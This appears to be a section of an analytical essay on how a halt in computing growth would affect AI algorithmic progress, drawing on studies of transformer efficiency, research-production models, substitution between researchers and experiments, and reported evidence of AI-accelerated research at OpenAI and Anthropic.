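Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small transformers, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components saved less than half the computation.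 Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so some of the improvements overlap.

Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared models of different sizes. Before the transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target for loss, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023:

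| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All of these together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. In a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of inventions might have improved efficiency only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. That is close to the rate Cotra assumed in 2020, and at her rate a hardware halt would delay TAI by decades.

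A halt today would be less damaging than that comparison suggests. It would freeze training runs at around 10²⁷ FLOP, but developers who adopted a new design that works best in large runs would immediately get its full benefit at that scale. They would lose the further gains from using the same design in ever larger runs. They would also struggle to find designs that help only beyond the frozen scale, because these might look mediocre, or even worse than existing ones, in every test they could run.

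The result also casts doubt on the usual measurements of algorithmic progress. If developers keep training the same kind of transformer with more computation each year, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but remains a constant two times that of an ordinary transformer. Some of the threefold annual improvement that forecasters attribute to algorithms may therefore come from larger training runs, and would disappear if those runs stopped growing.

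The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the LSTM's scaling trend could change it considerably. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which by one estimate are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. It is good evidence that the effects of scale and algorithms are hard to separate, but weaker evidence about how much progress would continue without growth in computation.

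### If progress depends only on experiments

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the extreme case, in which algorithmic progress depends on experimental computation and not on the number of researchers. They use METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete half the time, as their measure of ability. Two equations describe the model:

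Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training computation and E is experimental computation. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

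growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

Suppose experimental computation grows at a steady rate. If algorithms improve too fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, E^λ outgrows A^β and progress speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles where the two grow equally fast:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The last step links effective compute to ability. Time horizons and computation both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model requires F to be a power law with some exponent γ. If training and experimental computation both grow at a rate g, then:

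growth of Y = γ × (g + (λ/β) × g) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The factor multiplying g is constant, so halving the growth of computation halves the growth of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so time horizons should grow about 0.9 times as fast as computation. This fits OpenAI's record fairly well, since its computation and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

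They tested the power law on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use the same algorithms, so differences in ability should come mostly from computation. If the power law holds, time horizon should rise with training computation along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. One shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the families. The fit was worse for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text instead of using more text for larger models. After they adjusted for this, the shared slope explained 94.9%.

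This supports the power law over about four orders of magnitude, although most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. It does not test the more controversial assumption that experiments alone determine how fast algorithms improve. Algorithms were constant within each family, so the same straight lines could appear even if algorithmic progress depended only on researchers' effort.

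Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Their forecast has AI reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. If extra computation also has diminishing returns, as the slight levelling-off in the test might suggest, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

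All these delays come from slower growth in spending, because the forecast assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. If that improvement stopped, the delays would be longer. At the 2025 rates used earlier, growth in spending adds 0.40 orders of magnitude a year to computation and cheaper chips add 0.15. Without the contribution from cheaper chips, the growth rate of computation would fall by just over a quarter, and in this model algorithmic progress would eventually slow by the same proportion. A gap of five orders of magnitude would then take 6.7 years to close instead of 4.9, a delay of almost two years. The delay was ten months in the earlier calculation, which assumed that algorithmic progress would not slow.

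### What happens when computation is constant?

If budgets stop growing as well, experimental computation no longer grows at all. With E constant, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β)

Its solution is:

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β × r × t)^(1/β)

Here r is the growth rate just before the halt. After a long time, A grows in proportion to t^(1/β). Algorithms never stop improving, but each further factor of ten takes longer than the last. If algorithms were improving threefold a year before the halt, r is about 1.1, and the waiting times are:

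| Improvement needed | Threefold a year continues | Constant computation, β = 0.5 | Constant computation, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100-fold | 4 years | 16 years | 90 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6 years | 56 years | 900 years |

Nobody has a precise figure for β. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because doubling the research effort duplicates some work and so at most doubles the rate of discovery. If λ/β is 0.95, then β is at most about 1.05.

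The first tenfold improvement would arrive within a decade in either case, so TAI might be only modestly delayed if it is close when computing power stops growing. But a gap of five orders of magnitude would take centuries to close, compared with 10.5 years if budgets stayed flat and algorithms kept their 2025 pace. The assumption about how fast algorithms improve after a halt matters more than any other assumption about the halt, and the equation behind it leaves out researchers.

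### Adding researchers to the equation

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues include human labour, L:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The exponent α is labour's share of research effort. For OpenAI it is estimated at 0.67, which makes people about twice as important as experimental computation. With this value, halving the growth of computation reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its computation, and because slower growth in computation also affects training directly.

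Labour matters more if computing power stops growing completely. Algorithms then improve at a long-run rate of (λ/β) × α × the growth rate of L. With these figures, they would keep improving about 1.35-fold a year as long as the number of researchers kept growing 1.6-fold a year. A company with a flat budget could not hire at that rate for long. AIs doing research might fill the gap, since the same hardware can run more copies of an AI as it becomes more efficient.

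Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore define labour as:

L = H + A × K / c

H is the number of human researchers, K is the computation available for running AI researchers, and c is the computation each AI researcher needs at the starting level of efficiency. Even if K is constant, better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers, who can then improve the algorithms further.

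Whether this process keeps speeding up depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, careful thought and well-chosen small tests can make up for missing experiments, and progress accelerates when λ/β is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, a lack of experiments would hold back progress no matter how many talented researchers were available. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, as in the equation with α, progress accelerates only when λ/β is greater than 1/α, which is about 1.5 when α is 0.67.

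### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by shifting their spending towards computation, the two were probably easy to substitute for each other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold.

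They then counted only the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model, because results from small models may not carry over to large ones. These experiments became more expensive over the period, because the models grew faster than the price of computation fell. This measure gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

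The data cannot settle which version is right. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computation was always a third of its training computation. You's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that experiments used about nine times as much computation as final training runs. If the ratio changed much over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

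The second version makes a software explosion less likely, but it also makes a halt in computing growth less serious. If the supply of computation stopped growing, training runs would stop growing too, so the computation needed for a near-frontier experiment would stop rising. A company could run as many of these experiments each year as before, though it would lose the direct benefit of larger training runs.

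Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Davidson, who built the takeoff model described earlier, co-wrote the paper. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest runs, as the results of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest. But researchers can already make some predictions from very small runs, and AI researchers might find ways to improve those predictions.

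They are more optimistic about λ/β, citing estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If automated researchers needed as much computing power as current systems, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. If these values held and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. But OpenAI's 0.95 is just below the threshold of 1, and both sets of figures come from work by Ho and Whitfill, so the uncertainty about λ/β alone is large enough to change the answer.

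The AI Futures Project's model falls in the middle. In it, ten times as much experimental computation raises research effort about 2.5-fold, and extra coding labour can never raise it more than 15-fold. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI fully automates coding in 2030. If computation stops growing at the start of 2027, that date slips to 2039, but if growth stops two years later, it slips only to March 2031. Developers would keep the computation they already had, so the shortage relative to the old trend would build up gradually. Even the later stop would lengthen the time between automated coding and superintelligence from about 16 months to four years.

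### When does progress sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask directly whether progress could accelerate with no growth in staff or computation. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and multiply three effects to find out:

strength of the loop = return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms

The strength of the loop is the return to research, again λ/β, multiplied by the gain in research productivity that comes from more efficient algorithms. If the product is more than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. On Epoch AI's index of AI ability, algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient are worth roughly 6.5 points. If the return to research is about 1, one extra point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the strength to reach 1. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, each point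 is estimated to have added around 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the strength about 0.6.

A loop of strength 0.6 is too weak to sustain acceleration, but it would make a halt in computing growth much less severe. In the equation for constant computation, it has the same effect as reducing β by 60%. With an original β of 1, a 100-fold improvement would take about 12 years instead of 90, and a 1,000-fold improvement about 34 years instead of 900. With an original β of 0.5, they would take about 7 and 14 years.

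These shorter times assume that the loop stays equally strong, but AI may quickly use up the improvements it is best at finding. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Easily tested work, such as making code run faster, may speed up dramatically while the search for new network designs hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts.

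The loop could also get stronger. They found evidence that the 9% figure had been rising, and did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But they warned that algorithms have so far improved only while computing power was growing, so there is no historical example of what happens without that growth.

### Evidence from inside the AI companies

The strongest evidence that AI can speed up its own development is METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic nearly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

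Training computation was not growing faster, which is hard to reconcile with the strict version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress can become twice as fast only if computation also grows twice as fast. Faster growth in experimental computation could explain part of the discrepancy. The model also leaves out AI systems that do research, which seem to have become important soon after its data ended in 2025.

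METR's estimate has weaknesses. The index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in more ordinary work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

The acceleration at OpenAI looks smaller. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that the industry has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, only about 15% less.

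OpenAI's agents have become much better at research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks they completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers learning to choose more suitable tasks. Researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models, although some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas with an agent. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

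Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code Anthropic produces to argue that the true gain was more than twofold, though some colleagues disagreed. Controlled tests of earlier AI found much smaller gains. METR (2026) estimated that late-2025 tools saved one group of experienced programmers 18% of their time and another group 4%, and neither result ruled out a slowdown. These figures may be too low because some developers who expected large benefits probably avoided the study.

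None of this evidence comes from a company whose computing power had stopped growing. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they had more computing power as well as better agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI expects that computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

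A survey at OpenAI offers a rough way to compare computation with labour. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computation or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If losing either would hurt equally, then in the equation with α:

0.7^(1−α) = 0.6^α

This gives an α of about 0.41, so computation would account for 59% of research effort, compared with the 33% that Whitfill and colleagues used. The answers are guesses about a short period, and the method is crude. But at that α, self-sustaining acceleration would require a λ/β of about 2.4, above even the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite.
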